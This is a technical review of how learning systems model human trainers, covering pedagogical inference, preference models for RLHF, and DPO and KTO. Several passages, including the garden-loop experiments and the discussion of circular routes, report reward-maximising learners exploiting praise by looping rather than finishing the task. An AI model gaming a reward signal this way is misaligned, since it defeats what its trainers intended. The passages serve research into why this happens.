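In the trainer models so far, people give feedback to report a judgement. Even COACH's trainer, whose standard rises with the learner's ability, praises an action because it was better than usual. But a trainer can also choose a signal for its effect on the learner. Someone training a dog with praise and biscuits might save the biscuits for runs that were exactly right, so that the dog can tell them from near misses. A learner that expects this should interpret praise without a biscuit differently from one that doesn't.

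### Three steps of reasoning

Suppose the dog has run to a point on the left edge, and the run was either the best one possible or a near miss, with equal probability. A trainer who simply reports a judgement thinks that praise suits both kinds of run and that a biscuit suits only the best. They always praise a near miss, and after a best run they give praise or a biscuit equally often. The reasoning then builds up like this:

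1. A literal learner applies Bayes' rule to this trainer model. Praise follows half of the best runs and all of the near misses, so after praise the probability of "best" is 0.5 / (0.5 + 1), or 33%. After a biscuit it is 100%.
2. A teacher works out what the literal learner would conclude, and favours signals that would make it believe the truth. After a best run, a biscuit would give the truth a probability of 1 and praise would give it 1/3. If the teacher chooses in proportion to these numbers, they give a biscuit three times out of four. After a near miss they always praise, because a biscuit would mislead the learner completely.
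3. A teaching-aware learner applies Bayes' rule to the teacher's habits. Praise now follows only a quarter of the best runs, so after praise the probability of "best" is 0.25 / (0.25 + 1), or 20%.

The two learners receive the same praise, and one puts "best" at 33% and the other at 20%. The teaching-aware learner has taken into account that a teacher would probably have used a biscuit. In general form, the three steps are

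literal learner: L(target | signal) ∝ P(signal | target) × P(target)

teacher: T(signal | target) ∝ L(target | signal)^α

teaching-aware learner: L′(target | signal) ∝ T(signal | target) × P(target)

The exponent α, which is 1 in the example, sets how strongly the teacher prefers the more informative signal. If α is very large, the teacher gives a biscuit for every best run, so a run that gets only praise was not a best run.

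Advise, SABL, I-SABL and ABLUF are all literal learners in this sense. Their trainer models can be elaborate, but none represents a trainer who thinks about what the learner will conclude.

### Praise as a message

People might expect a learner to treat praise as information, or as a reward to maximise, as much of psychology has assumed. It helps to know which before asking whether people reason like the teacher in step 2. Ho and colleagues used the praise-collecting loop to distinguish the two. Someone who expects the learner to maximise reward should avoid giving feedback that makes a loop rewarding to repeat, while someone who is marking steps as right or wrong has no reason to avoid it.

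Nearly everyone in the garden experiment left such a loop, even though most expected the praise to outweigh the scolding. When asked, 35 of the 39 said that a dog would prefer two scoldings followed by four praises to nothing. The kind of reward made little difference. In a follow-up with 80 people, half could use only physical signals (a shock, a tap, a rub or a biscuit) and half only words. Loops appeared in the feedback of 36 of the 40 people in the first group and 35 of the 40 in the second.

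However, the 39 participants gave feedback in different ways. Ho and colleagues grouped them by their responses and found that 15 mostly praised correct steps and scolded wrong ones. Another 16 praised any step onto the path, even one leading away from the house, and scolded steps into the garden. They may have wanted to teach the dog to stay on the path first, or expected it to recognise types of ground. SABL would have to treat much of this second group's praise as mistaken.

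Each of those people responded only once to each move, and to a different dog each time, so they could not notice a problem and correct it. In a second experiment, Ho and colleagues had 37 people train one dog over eight "days" while its scripted behaviour improved. On the last day the dog walked the loop, which still earned +0.67 on average, with a positive total from 24 people. When 41 others trained a dog that performed perfectly for seven days before walking the loop, the average total was +0.19, which was not significantly above zero. Praise for correct steps had shrunk but was still clearly positive, although it would have disappeared by then if feedback followed the advantage exactly.

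The most demanding test used programs that actually learned. In each of three experiments, 180 people each trained one of six learners for ten days. Four of the learners maximised long-run reward, and two inferred the target policy from the feedback. People taught all six to stay on the path. They could also teach the two inferring learners to go into the house, but the reward-maximising learners often stayed outside collecting praise, and those that were better at maximising reward tended to do worse. The results were similar when the learner never explored at random, and when it appeared as a four-year-old boy instead of a dog.

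In simulations, a trainer could teach all six learners by giving a large reward for entering the house, giving none for the steps along the way, and punishing wrong moves. But people didn't reduce their praise for intermediate steps any more with the reward-maximising learners than with the others.

The experiments are also relevant to the short lists of candidate tasks that Loftin and colleagues used in their grid world. One inferring learner considered 2,592 possible policies, and the other considered only the 398 that were optimal for some simple assignment of rewards to squares. The longer list worked better in these experiments because many tasks on the shorter one made the path itself rewarding, so praise for walking along it fitted those tasks too.

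These results are good evidence that people don't intend their praise as a reward for the learner to maximize. They are much weaker evidence for step 2, because the learners that made inferences from feedback took it literally. A trainer who reported "right" and "wrong" without considering the learner would produce the same loops. People who kept praising a dog that walked in circles were hardly choosing signals for their effect on that dog, unless they had a fixed and mistaken idea of how it learned.

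There is some evidence that people look for a message in the feedback they receive. Sarin, Ho and colleagues (2021), in *Punishment is Organized around Principles of Communicative Inference*, found that people expect a harmless punishment that communicates something to work as well as a harmful one. Ho and colleagues also describe older studies by Meyer and others in which students who believed the teacher knew their ability took praise as a bad sign and criticism as a good one. Like the teaching-aware dog, these students considered why the teacher had chosen that signal.

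### Showing a task instead of just doing it

Demonstrations provide clearer evidence that people choose signals for their effect. *Showing versus Doing* (Ho, Littman and colleagues, 2016) applied the first two steps of this reasoning to routes through a grid. A person who is only doing a task tends to take efficient routes. An observer uses Bayes' rule to infer which rewards would explain the route, and a person who is showing the task picks a route that will lead the observer to the correct rewards. Similarly, someone teaching the concept "even numbers" should choose the examples {2, 18, 202} over {2, 2, 2}, because the latter suggest that the concept is "the number 2".

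In the first experiment, 59 people moved to one of three possible goals. The doing group got a bonus for reaching the goal, and the showing group got a bonus if a partner could work out its location from their moves. One goal could be reached equally well by going right then up or up then right, but going right first also looked like the start of a trip to a different goal. Over three trials with a given goal, the showing group took the more informative route 1.82 times on average, compared with 1.05 for the doing group. The difference is modest, but reaching the goal already revealed its location, so the route hardly mattered.

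People had more to communicate in the second experiment. Each of three tile colours could be safe or dangerous, giving eight possible combinations, and the demonstrator knew which one applied. People showing the task went out of their way to step on safe colours, and some walked back and forth between them. Those showing the task returned to earlier squares 1.38 times on average, compared with 0.10 for those only doing it.

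Ho and colleagues then gave both sets of routes to a standard inverse reinforcement learning program, which assumes that the person is only doing the task. It recovered the rewards more accurately from the showing group's routes. So a learner can benefit from teaching even if it doesn't model the person as a teacher.

A perfect teacher would also choose the kind of feedback to give, and the best kind depends on how much the teacher can provide. *Multi-Modal, Multi-Environment Machine Teaching for Robust Reward Learning* (Larian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) compared demonstrations, comparisons between two routes, corrections and emergency stops by how far each narrowed down the possible rewards. With five pieces of feedback, demonstrations narrowed down the rewards most, since each one implies that the chosen actions are better than all the alternatives. With unlimited feedback, comparisons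 did best because they can rank any two routes, including poor ones that no demonstrator would take.

### Which assumption is safer

A designer rarely knows whether a trainer will teach or only report. In *Literal or Pedagogic Human?*, Milli and Dragan (2019) asked which of the two a robot should assume, and proved a general result about the four pairings of trainer and assumption. The table illustrates the result with the biscuit example. It shows the learner's average surprise at the truth, measured as −log₂ of the probability it gave to the right answer. Lower is better, and a learner that received no signal would score 1 bit.

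| Trainer | Literal learner | Teaching-aware learner |
|---|---|---|
| Reports a judgement | 0.69 | 0.74 |
| Teaches | 0.49 | 0.45 |

From best to worst, the order is 0.45, 0.49, 0.69, 0.74, and Milli and Dragan show that the pairings come in this order (ties are possible) in any task where the person and the robot share the same payoff. The proof has three steps:

1. With a teaching person, the teaching-aware robot does at least as well as the literal one, because its model of the person is correct.
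2. With a literal robot, a teaching person does at least as well as a literal one, because they have adapted their behaviour to that robot.
3. With a literal person, the literal robot does at least as well as the teaching-aware one, because now its model is the correct one.

Wrongly assuming a literal person (0.49) is therefore never worse than wrongly assuming a teaching one (0.74). A robot that assumes a literal person misses some of what a teacher means, but the teacher's signals are clear enough to make up for it. A robot that assumes a teacher sees hidden meaning in a literal person's choices where there is none.

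The result is a limited guide for a designer, because it compares pairings that differ in both the person and the robot, and the designer can choose only the robot. In the biscuit example, switching from the literal robot to the teaching-aware one gains 0.04 bits with a teaching trainer and loses 0.05 with a reporting one. The switch helps on average if the chance that the trainer teaches is above about 57%. The theorem doesn't determine whether the gain or the loss will be larger in a given task. It does guarantee that the literal robot's worse result across the two kinds of trainer is at least as good as the teaching-aware robot's, so the literal robot is the cautious choice.

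Milli and Dragan then tested both robots on the demonstrations with coloured tiles. As the theory predicts, the teaching-aware robot did worst with people who were only doing the task. Surprisingly, the literal robot was also slightly more accurate with people who were trying to teach, although that difference was not significant. The teaching-aware robot should have done better with this group, as it did by a wide margin with simulated teachers.

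Part of the explanation is that some people who are asked to teach do not do so in the way the model expects. The literal model better described 30% of the people in the teaching group. When Milli and Dragan added this mixture to their simulations, the teaching-aware robot's accuracy fell by about ten percentage points, to 90%, and the literal robot's hardly changed. But the teaching-aware robot would still have been ahead after this drop, so people must also have departed from the model in ways the study did not identify.

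A more accurate model of the person didn't help either. A mixture of the literal and teaching models predicted people's moves far better than either one alone, yet a robot that used it was no better at inferring the rewards. Milli and Dragan show how this can happen with an example that applies to feedback as well as demonstrations. Suppose each trainer wants either A or B and sends one of three signals. In nine past cases, those who wanted A sent the first signal twice and the second once, while those who wanted B sent the second twice and the third four times, so only the second signal is ambiguous.

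One model gives the second signal a probability of 1/3 under both targets, so a learner that uses it can conclude nothing from that signal, even though the model makes the whole record four times as probable as a rival model does. The rival gives the signal a probability of 1/3 under A and 2/3 under B. The figure for B is too high, but the signal did come from B in two cases out of three, so the rival leads to better guesses. (The paper prints one exponent wrongly, but the corrected figures support the claim.) A learner infers the target from how a signal's probability differs between targets, and a model can get this difference wrong even if it predicts behaviour well overall.

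### Helping after a single move

The case for the teaching-aware robot is stronger when the person can adapt to it. Lazarski and Fernández Fisac (2026), in *Corrigible Assistance in One Round*, study assistance games, in which a person and a robot work towards a goal that only the person knows. In their example, two blocks are already stacked, and the person and the robot will each add one more. The target is either shape A, which needs both new blocks at the side, or shape B, which needs one at the side and one on top, in either order.

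Suppose the robot starts out 20% sure of A, and the person, who does want A, puts a block at the side. A literal robot assumes the person acts as if working alone. Someone building A alone would always choose the side, and someone building B would do so half the time, so the probability of A rises only to 0.2 / (0.2 + 0.4), or 33%. B is still more likely, so the robot puts its block on top and completes B. If the person had started on top, the robot would have been certain of B. Neither first move gets the person shape A, and the same is true whenever the robot's initial probability for A is below one third.

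A teaching-aware robot reasons that someone who wanted B would have started on top, because even a literal robot would then be certain of the goal. It therefore takes a block at the side to mean A. Either order is equally good for building B, so the person loses nothing by signalling this way. Lazarski and Fernández Fisac prove that when every goal has its own signal and no signal sets the person back, a single round of this reasoning gives the best possible result. Their algorithm checks whether a task meets these conditions. The extra computation grows only in proportion to the number of goals times the number of actions available to each partner, whereas solving assistance games exactly usually takes too much computation to be practical.

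They acknowledge Milli and Dragan's concern but argue that, even if its model of the person is inaccurate, the teaching-aware robot responds more to what people do and so gives them more control. Their own example shows both sides of the argument. With the robot 20% sure of A at the start, and A in fact the goal 20% of the time, the pair completes the right shape this often:

| Person | Literal robot | Teaching-aware robot |
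|---|---|---|
| Acts as if alone | 80% | 60% |
| Chooses the first block as a signal | 80% | 100% |

The teaching-aware robot gains 20 points with one kind of person and loses 20 with the other. If A is the goal 30% of the time, it gains 30 points and loses only 5, so the balance depends heavily on the task. The failures also differ, because someone who wants B and gets A from the teaching-aware robot can learn to start on top next time, while someone who wants A can never get it from the literal robot.

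The study involved no people, and real people may not reason as carefully as its theory requires. In the theory, a person who wants B has a reason to start on top only because they imagine a literal robot that sometimes makes mistakes and would make fewer after that move. If the imagined robot is fairly erratic (a rationality setting of 1), starting on top is worth 0.44 points more, where each correct block earns 1 point and each wrong one loses 1. If it is nearly perfect (a setting of 10), the advantage shrinks to about 0.003 points. A perfectly rational person would still start on top, but a real person probably wouldn't notice so small a difference.

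### How far people take the reasoning

The three steps can continue, with a second teacher choosing signals for the teaching-aware learner, a third learner allowing for that teacher, and so on. In the biscuit example, the probability of "best" after praise goes from 33% to 20%, then to 14% and 11%. In theory, each further level helps as long as both sides reach it. But the first extra level makes the largest difference in this example, and the later ones make the learner increasingly confident about a habit the trainer may not have.

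The effort also grows quickly in longer tasks. The model in *Showing versus Doing* has to list possible routes and leave out the long and improbable ones. A trainer who planned the feedback for ten runs, with approval, disapproval or silence after each, would have to compare 3¹⁰ (59,049) sequences.

People do at least part of this reasoning in some settings. In *Teachers recruit mentalizing regions to represent learners’ beliefs*, Vélez, Chen and colleagues had 28 people choose examples to teach others how to answer multiple-choice questions. The model that best described their choices selects examples by their effect on the learner's beliefs. But this reasoning is hard, and *Mentalizing and heuristics as distinct cognitive strategies in human teaching* describes rules of thumb as an easier alternative. Harootonian, Niv and colleagues (2024) report in *Modeling Cognitive Strategies in Teaching*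 that people adjust how they teach to avoid mental effort. Avoiding that effort may be sensible, since in a formal model by Quillien and Taylor Davies (2026), agents with limited resources often do best by tracking which facts someone else also knows, without representing that person's beliefs in full.

*Do Large Language Models Mentalize When They Teach?* (Harootonian, Ho and colleagues, 2026) tests twelve language models, none newer than 2025, on the same kind of teaching problem. A learner walks from the top of a network to the bottom, collecting points, but knows only some of the links. The teacher sees the whole network and the learner's path, and reveals one link. A careful teacher infers from the path which links the learner is missing. A simpler rule is to reveal the link between the most valuable nodes, whether or not the learner already knows it.

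Human scores fell into two clusters, which is consistent with some people reasoning about the learner and others using a simpler rule. Most language models scored near the top, and the careful-teacher model best accounted for their choices. Harootonian and colleagues caution that this doesn't prove the language models represent what a learner knows, because a well-learned shortcut could produce the same choices.

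One result suggests that language models arrive at their answers differently from people. People taught better when they first had to mark three links that the learner probably didn't know, and the improvement lasted after the marking stopped. The language models also marked sensible links, but doing so didn't reliably improve their teaching and made some of them teach worse.

The task involved revealing facts instead of giving praise. But if the pattern carries over to feedback, language models would be poor stand-ins for human trainers when testing a teaching-aware learner. They would behave like the ideal teacher far more consistently than people do, so the learner would perform better in simulation than with a human trainer.

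## Models of the person in reward learning and language-model training

People can also train an agent by comparing examples of behaviour, rather than praising or criticising what it has just done. A person watches two short clips of a robot, or reads two answers from a language model, and picks the better one. A program fits a reward model, a function that scores behaviour, to many such choices, and reinforcement learning then finds a policy that scores well. This is the usual form of reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), and a trainer who judges a language model this way is usually called a "rater".

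Zhang and colleagues put feedback on single actions in one framework and choices between behaviours in another. But both need a trainer model, because a choice is evidence about reward only if the designer assumes some link between what people value and what they choose.

### From choices to rewards

The most common assumption is the Boltzmann model, in which the probability of choosing an option c grows exponentially with its value:

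P(c) = e^(β × r(c)) / [sum of e^(β × r(c′)) over every option c′]

Here r(c) is the value of option c to the person, and β describes how reliably they pick the best option. If β is zero they choose at random, and as β grows they come closer to always choosing the best option. Many learners pick their own actions by the same rule, with 1/β as the temperature.

With two options, the formula becomes the Bradley–Terry model:

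P(A over B) = 1 / (1 + e^(−β × [r(A) − r(B)]))

Suppose a rater values answer A at 3 and answer B at 2. With β = 1 they pick A 73% of the time, and with β = 3 they pick it 95% of the time. They would also pick A 95% of the time with β = 1 if B were worth 0. The probability depends only on β times the difference in value, so one person's choices can't show whether they have strong preferences and choose carelessly or have mild preferences and choose carefully. Programs usually set β to 1, so any difference in β changes the scale of the learned rewards instead.

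Advise assumes the same consistency C for every label. Under Bradley–Terry, raters make mistakes often when two options have similar values and rarely when the values are far apart. A rater with β = 1 is as reliable as an Advise trainer with C = 0.8 when the options differ in value by 1.39.

The program fits the reward model by maximising the total log-probability of the choices people made. Each choice of A over B raises A's score and lowers B's, in proportion to the probability the model had assigned to B being chosen.

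### Corrections, demonstrations and the off switch

Jeon, Milli and Dragan (2020), in *Reward-rational (implicit) choice*, apply the Boltzmann formula to many kinds of feedback besides comparisons. The designer has to specify the options the person was choosing from and a "grounding", which turns each option into robot behaviour that a reward function can score.

| Feedback | Options | Behaviour that each option stands for |
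|---|---|---|
| Comparison | The two clips | The clip itself |
| Demonstration | Every route the person could have shown | That route |
| Correction | Every push the person could have given the robot | The planned route, bent smoothly to pass through the new position |
| Switching off | Press the switch or do nothing | Staying put from now on, or carrying on as planned |
| Approval or disapproval | +1 or −1 | What the robot did, or what the person expected it to do |
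| Instruction | Every instruction the person could have given | Any route that fits the instruction, all equally likely |

Suppose a robot is about to cross a rug. If the owner doesn't mind, carrying on is worth 2 more than stopping, and if the owner does mind, it is worth 2 less. With β = 1, the owner presses the off switch with probability 0.12 in the first case and 0.88 in the second. If the robot starts with even odds, a press should raise its probability that the owner minds to 88%, and no press should lower it to 12%. Doing nothing is one of the owner's options, so it counts as evidence in this model, as silence does in SABL.

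Jeon and colleagues cite Advise as an example of reward and punishment, but they interpret the signals differently. Advise takes a "right" label to mean that the action was the best one. In their version approval means that the robot did better than expected, which is closer to COACH:

P(approval) = 1 / (1 + e^(−β × [r(what it did) − r(what the person expected)]))

The formula has only two options, so it cannot represent silence. Adding silence as a third option would require a behaviour for it to stand for, and it is hard to think of one. Silence is often a habit, which SABL's μ values describe directly.

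The formula in the instruction row compares the instruction with the alternatives, as a teaching-aware learner does. A robot that stands still has obeyed "Do not go into the water", but someone who wanted it to stand still would have chosen a different instruction.

When the person didn't choose from an explicit list, the designer has to guess what options they had, and Jeon and colleagues warn that a wrong guess can make the inference wrong. For example, if someone leads a robot over the carpet because the paved path is locked, but the robot counts the paved path as an option, it will infer that the person likes it to walk on carpet.

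They also give a reason for the exponential. If we know only how far a person's choices fall short of the best on average, the Boltzmann model is the distribution that adds no further assumptions. A larger shortfall means a lower β.

### The two families compared

| | Feedback on single actions | Reward learning from choices |
|---|---|---|
| What the program learns | A policy | A reward function, which a second step turns into a policy |
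| Need to know how actions change the situation | None with a separate table for each situation; essential for a list of candidate tasks | Essential for interpreting demonstrations and regret; otherwise the second step can use trial and error |
| Silence | SABL, I-SABL and ABLUF use it; Advise and COACH ignore it | Comparisons rarely allow it; the off-switch model uses it |
| The trainer's parameters | I-SABL, ABLUF and extensions of Advise learn them during training | Most programs use one β for everybody |
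| Judgements needed | Tens to hundreds in small tasks | Hundreds for a simple robot, tens of thousands for a language model |
| Uncertainty | SABL keeps a probability for every action; COACH keeps only its current policy | Most programs keep only the best-fitting reward function |

Learning a reward is attractive mainly because the reward can still apply when the usual route is blocked or the environment is new. But Larian and colleagues prove that even unlimited feedback in a single environment can leave the reward ambiguous. For example, no feedback in a garden without flowers can show how much the trainer cares about flowers. Their algorithm first picks environments that reveal different parts of the reward, then picks questions within them. The rewards it learned worked better in new environments than those learned from evenly spread questions.

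The number of judgements needed is a practical obstacle. *Interactive Groupwise Comparison for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Kompatscher, Shi and colleagues, 2025) reports that the standard method needs over 700 comparisons to teach a simulated robot to walk forward. The paper's interface lets people compare whole groups of clips, and experts produced 86.7% more preferences with it than with pairs. An earlier tool, CLRVis, turned one judgement about groups of m and n images into m × n pairs. A program that treats 25 pairs from one such judgement as independent evidence overcounts it, just as an Advise learner does when it counts one opinion repeated five times as five opinions.

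Bayes' rule applies to rewards as it does to policies, but the calculation is often intractable. Jeon and colleagues note that most programs therefore approximate it or keep a single best estimate. A program that keeps track of its uncertainty can choose which questions to ask. In Jeon and colleagues' experiments, demonstrations were the most informative feedback at first and comparisons were later, much as Larian and colleagues found.

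### Outcomes or decisions

For a clip of several steps, Bradley–Terry leaves open what "value" means. Most work uses the sum of the rewards within the clip. Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues (2022), in *Models of human preference for learning reward functions*, propose that people instead judge regret, the amount that the actions in the clip gave up compared with the best possible ones:

regret = sum over the clip of [V*(s) − Q*(s, a)]

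V* and Q* are V and Q from the advantage, computed for an optimal policy instead of the learner's current one. An optimal action has zero regret and every other action has positive regret, however well the learner usually performs. Unlike Q* − V*, COACH's advantage can be positive.

Suppose a dog is five steps from the door and each step has a reward of −1. In one clip it takes two steps towards the door, and in another it takes two steps away. Both clips have a summed reward of −2, so a rater who judged by summed reward would have no preference. The first clip has a regret of 0 because the dog has wasted no steps. The second leaves the dog seven steps from the door, so it will need nine steps in total instead of five, which gives a regret of 4. With β = 1, the regret model predicts that a rater will choose the first clip 98% of the time.

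Knox and colleagues tested the two accounts with Mechanical Turk workers and a delivery van on a 10 × 10 grid. Reaching the destination earned $50, hitting a sheep cost $50, and most moves cost a dollar or two. People learned these amounts by driving the van themselves, then compared 40 to 50 pairs of short clips. After excluding people who had misunderstood the task or weren't paying attention, the researchers had 1,812 choices from 50 people. They scored each model by its average surprise at the choices, where lower is better:

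| Model | Average surprise (−ln of the probability) |
|---|---|
| Guessing | 0.69 |
| Summed reward | 0.62 |
| Regret | 0.57 |

The regret model does better, but neither model predicts individual choices well. A model would score 0.57 if it gave every actual choice a probability of 57%. Answers of "same" partly explain the poor scores, since the best (lowest) score either formula can get on them is 0.69.

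A more direct test used pairs of clips with the same difference in summed reward. People still tended to prefer the clip in which the van's prospects improved more between start and end, which summed reward cannot explain. The regret model also produced near-optimal driving more often when the program learned from few choices, though both models succeeded with many. This comparison gave the summed-reward model an advantage, because Knox and colleagues had collected a second batch of choices solely to help it. Without that batch, it produced driving worse than random.

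The experiment cannot show that people judge decisions rather than outcomes. Each move on this grid had a certain result, and without chance, regret is the drop in the van's prospects over the clip. Someone who looked only at where the van ended up and what it had earned on the way would therefore make the same choices as someone who judged its decisions. The two judgments can differ when luck affects the result. For example, a person who buys a lottery ticket and wins has made a bad decision with a good outcome, and raters might reasonably judge either.

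Regret also has a theoretical advantage. Suppose we raise the reward for every step in the dog's task from -1 to 1. Two clips of equal length gain the same amount, so comparing them by summed reward gives the same result as before. But a dog that earns 1 per step should never go inside, so the praise-collecting loop returns. Knox and colleagues prove that unlimited choices based on regret always identify the optimal policies, while choices based on summed reward sometimes don't. However, regret takes more computation, because V* and Q* change every time the program adjusts its reward function.

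In a sequel, *Learning Optimal Advantage from Preferences and Mistaking it for Reward* (2023), Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues asked why the summed-reward model works so often if people don't follow it. If people judge by regret, a program built on the summed-reward model learns the advantage relative to an optimal policy. Using the exact advantage as a reward does no harm, because the best action in every situation scores zero and a learner can't gain by planning ahead. But if small errors in the estimate give some circular route a total slightly above zero, the learner can get stuck in a loop again. Choosing the action with the highest score at each step, as TAMER does, avoids this.

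### What raters expect the learner to do next

Regret assumes that the learner will behave optimally after the clip ends. Dandekar, Deshmukh and colleagues (2025), in *A Descriptive and Normative Theory of Human Beliefs in RLHF*, replace this assumption with the rater's belief about what the learner can do. In their example, a car can take a short road along a cliff or a longer road inland. The cliff road is better for a perfect driver and worse for a clumsy one.

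In their study, one group first watched a simulated car drive well, a second watched it drift across lanes and crash, and a third watched neither. Everyone then compared 15 pairs of clips, each with one clip of faster driving and one of more cautious driving. The analysis included 46 people per group and used only the answers they were extremely confident about. Those who had seen the crash favoured caution more than those who had seen good driving (p = 0.015). The effect was small, and neither group differed significantly from the third.

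This fits the experiment in which people praised a step from one dog and criticised the same step from another, but the mechanism may be different. In COACH, a poor record lowers the standard for praise, whereas here it makes raters favour behaviour that a poor driver could carry out safely.

Accurate beliefs about the learner usually led to better policies in simulation. A learner that moved at random half the time near a cliff earned an average return of −7.4 when raters knew this, compared with −8.5 when they assumed it had perfect control. For a learner with perfect control, the return fell from 7.9 to 3.5 when raters assumed the same random movement. Dandekar and colleagues recommend showing raters typical examples of the learner's current behaviour before they choose.

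Other models also count what happens after the clip. In *Choice Between Partial Trajectories* (2024), Marklund and Van Roy add the future reward that the person expects to the reward within the clip. They show that a program can work out the person's goals even when this expectation is mistaken. *SP3O* (2026) adds the value of the last situation and action, and describes this model as falling between summed reward and regret. The choice of model also matters for simulated raters. *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025) has its simulated raters compare whole runs, because labelling short clips by summed reward would not match human judgements.

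Hatgis-Kessell, Knox and colleagues (2025), in *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF*, tried to make people's choices fit the preference model instead of changing the model. Displaying each clip's summed reward or regret moved people's choices towards the displayed quantity, but calculating either quantity requires already knowing the reward. Teaching people to judge by one of the two quantities also worked when they then compared clips from the same task. In a new task, the training still worked for summed reward but not for regret, probably because regret is tiring to work out. Changing only the wording of the question had less consistent effects.

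### Why DPO keeps the same choice model

Direct preference optimization (DPO), introduced by Rafailov and colleagues, trains a language model on comparisons without a separate reward model. It starts from the usual RLHF objective, which is to maximise reward minus a penalty, of strength α, for drifting away from a reference model (normally the language model before this stage of training). The derivation has three steps:

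1. The policy π that best meets this objective gives each answer y a probability proportional to π_ref(y) × e^(r(y)/α), where π_ref is the reference model.
2. Solving for the reward gives r(y) = α × ln[π(y)/π_ref(y)] plus a constant that is the same for every answer to the prompt.
3. Bradley–Terry uses only the difference between two rewards, so the constant cancels:

P(A over B) = 1 / (1 + e^(−α × {ln[π(A)/π_ref(A)] − ln[π(B)/π_ref(B)]}))

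Suppose training has doubled the probability of answer A and halved that of answer B. The formula predicts that raters choose A 80% of the time if α = 1 and 53% of the time if α = 0.1. The program adjusts the language model itself to make such predictions match the raters' choices as closely as possible.

DPO removes the separate reward model but keeps the Bradley–Terry model, and it still assumes that every rater has the same values and the same reliability. Dandekar and colleagues make this point about direct methods in general.

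The dispute about regret matters less here. When a rater compares two answers to one prompt and nothing follows, V* is the same for both, so summed reward and regret make the same prediction. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues note that most language-model training is of this kind. The two can differ in a conversation, where a clarifying question may have little value in itself but still be the best reply because of what it leads to. If raters choose it for that reason, their choices reveal the advantage, and a model trained to produce the highest-scoring reply will correctly ask the question. Knox and colleagues (2023) argue that this explains the training of chatbots better than the standard account, which must assume that later turns don't count.

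### Learning from a single thumbs-up

DPO needs two answers to the same prompt. Kahneman–Tversky optimization (KTO), introduced by Ethayarajh and colleagues in 2024, learns from approval or disapproval of single answers. Its model of people comes from prospect theory, Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky's account of decisions under risk. In this account, people judge outcomes as gains or losses from a reference point, feel losses more strongly than equal gains, and are less sensitive to changes further from that point.

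Write R(y) for ln[π(y)/π_ref(y)], the quantity that DPO treats as reward, and z for its average over the answers the model currently gives. With σ(x) = 1/(1 + e^(−x)), KTO assigns a labelled answer the value

w₊ × σ(b × [R(y) − z]) if the person approved

w₋ × σ(b × [z − R(y)]) if the person disapproved

and training maximises the average. The reference point is z, and b sets how quickly sensitivity fades. Making w₋ larger than w₊ expresses aversion to losses, although designers can also use the two weights to balance a dataset that has more of one label.

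If both weights are 1, these values are the probabilities of approval and disapproval in Jeon and colleagues' model, with z in place of what the person expected. Because z is an average over the language model's current answers, R(y) − z is a kind of advantage, as in COACH. In practice, the program uses one rough estimate of z for many prompts. The labels may also be old, in which case the program compares a judgement of an early version of the language model with a z estimated from a later one.

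KTO maximises the average probability of the labels, whereas a Bayesian learner would use their log-probability. Suppose b = 1 and someone disapproves of an answer that the model scores highly, with R(y) − z = 3. The gradient with respect to R(y) would have size 0.95 with log-probabilities, but in KTO it is only 0.045. The smaller gradient is sensible if the person pressed the wrong button, but if they were right, KTO will be slow to learn from them. KTO has no error rate to distinguish these cases. It also skips unlabelled answers, so it treats a user who presses the button only when annoyed the same as one who rates everything.

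Kim, Cho and colleagues (2026) compared DPO and KTO with their regret-based method, RePO, in *A Regret Minimization Framework on Preference Learning in Large Language Models*. RePO subtracts from DPO's score a penalty for how far the model that wrote the text strayed from the optimal policy later in the answer. With a small language model (1.7 billion parameters), the win rates on AlpacaEval 2, where another language model judges the answers, were 24% for DPO, 35% for KTO and 37% for RePO. On a second test, Arena-Hard, KTO scored 30% and RePO 27%.

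These comparisons of training methods are useful, but they are weak evidence about people because the preference data were synthetic. RePO's success doesn't show that human raters think in terms of regret, and KTO's success doesn't show that they are averse to losses.

### Raters who disagree

Giving each rater their own β is the simplest way to represent expertise, and Jeon and colleagues' formula for combining several signals already allows a separate β for each signal. Suppose one answer is better than another by 1 point. An expert with β = 2 picks it 88% of the time, and a novice with β = 0.5 picks it 62% of the time. The expert's choice counts as much as the choices of four novices. The program can learn the ratio between the two β values if both people judge the same pairs and want the same thing. If they want different things, a novice and a dissenter can look alike, because both often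 contradict the majority.

The same model can help decide whom to ask. Jeon and colleagues choose between types of feedback by expected information, minus the cost of the person's time if necessary, and the calculation works equally well for choosing between people. If the program assigns each of the two answers an equal probability of being better, the expert's choice provides 0.47 bits, about eleven times as much as the novice's 0.04. If the gap between the answers is 5 points, the figures are 1.00 and 0.61. A designer with a limited budget should therefore save the experts for answers that are close in quality.

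Differences in taste need a different model. Suppose 60% of raters value a short answer 2 points above a long one, 40% have the opposite preference, and β is 1 for everyone. Overall, raters choose the short answer 58% of the time. A single Bradley–Terry model fits this rate by scoring the short answer 0.31 points higher, a slight preference that no rater has.

A latent-group model assumes that each rater belongs to one of a few groups, each with its own reward function. The program alternates between estimating who belongs to which group and fitting each group's rewards, much as I-SABL alternates between the trainer's strategy and the policy. A few answers can be enough to identify a rater's group. If someone chooses the short answer in four out of five such comparisons, the odds are about 600 to 1 that they belong to the first group. But the dataset has to record who made each choice, because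 the 58% alone fits one population with a weak preference as well as it fits two groups with opposed preferences. The designer must also decide which group's reward the finished model should follow, since the statistics don't determine that.

Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues cite evidence that such differences are common. Raters interpret loose instructions such as "choose the more helpful answer" in different ways. Some also override their own judgement when they think their answers will shape a learning system. These raters are teaching in the sense of the previous section, but a Bradley–Terry model treats their choices as evidence of their own judgement.

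### What current training uses

Bradley–Terry is the trainer model most clearly established in language-model training. Knox and colleagues (2023) trace the summed-reward assumption through the published methods behind InstructGPT, ChatGPT, Sparrow and Llama 2. Kim and colleagues (2026) still describe RLHF as the dominant way to align language models with human preferences. The standard sequence is to train on example answers, fit a reward model and then apply reinforcement learning. DPO and its variants are alternatives that need less computation. Robotics research also continues to use Bradley–Terry. In *Reason-guided Human Reward Modeling for Preference-based Reinforcement Learning* (2026), people add a reason to each choice and the reward model also learns to predict the reasons, but the formula for the choice is unchanged.

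Developers no longer need a model of a person for tasks where a program can check the answer, as is often the case in mathematics and programming. Kim and colleagues attribute much recent progress in reasoning to training on such checks. Many studies also replace human raters with automatic ones, and the β in the formula then describes the reliability of the automatic rater.

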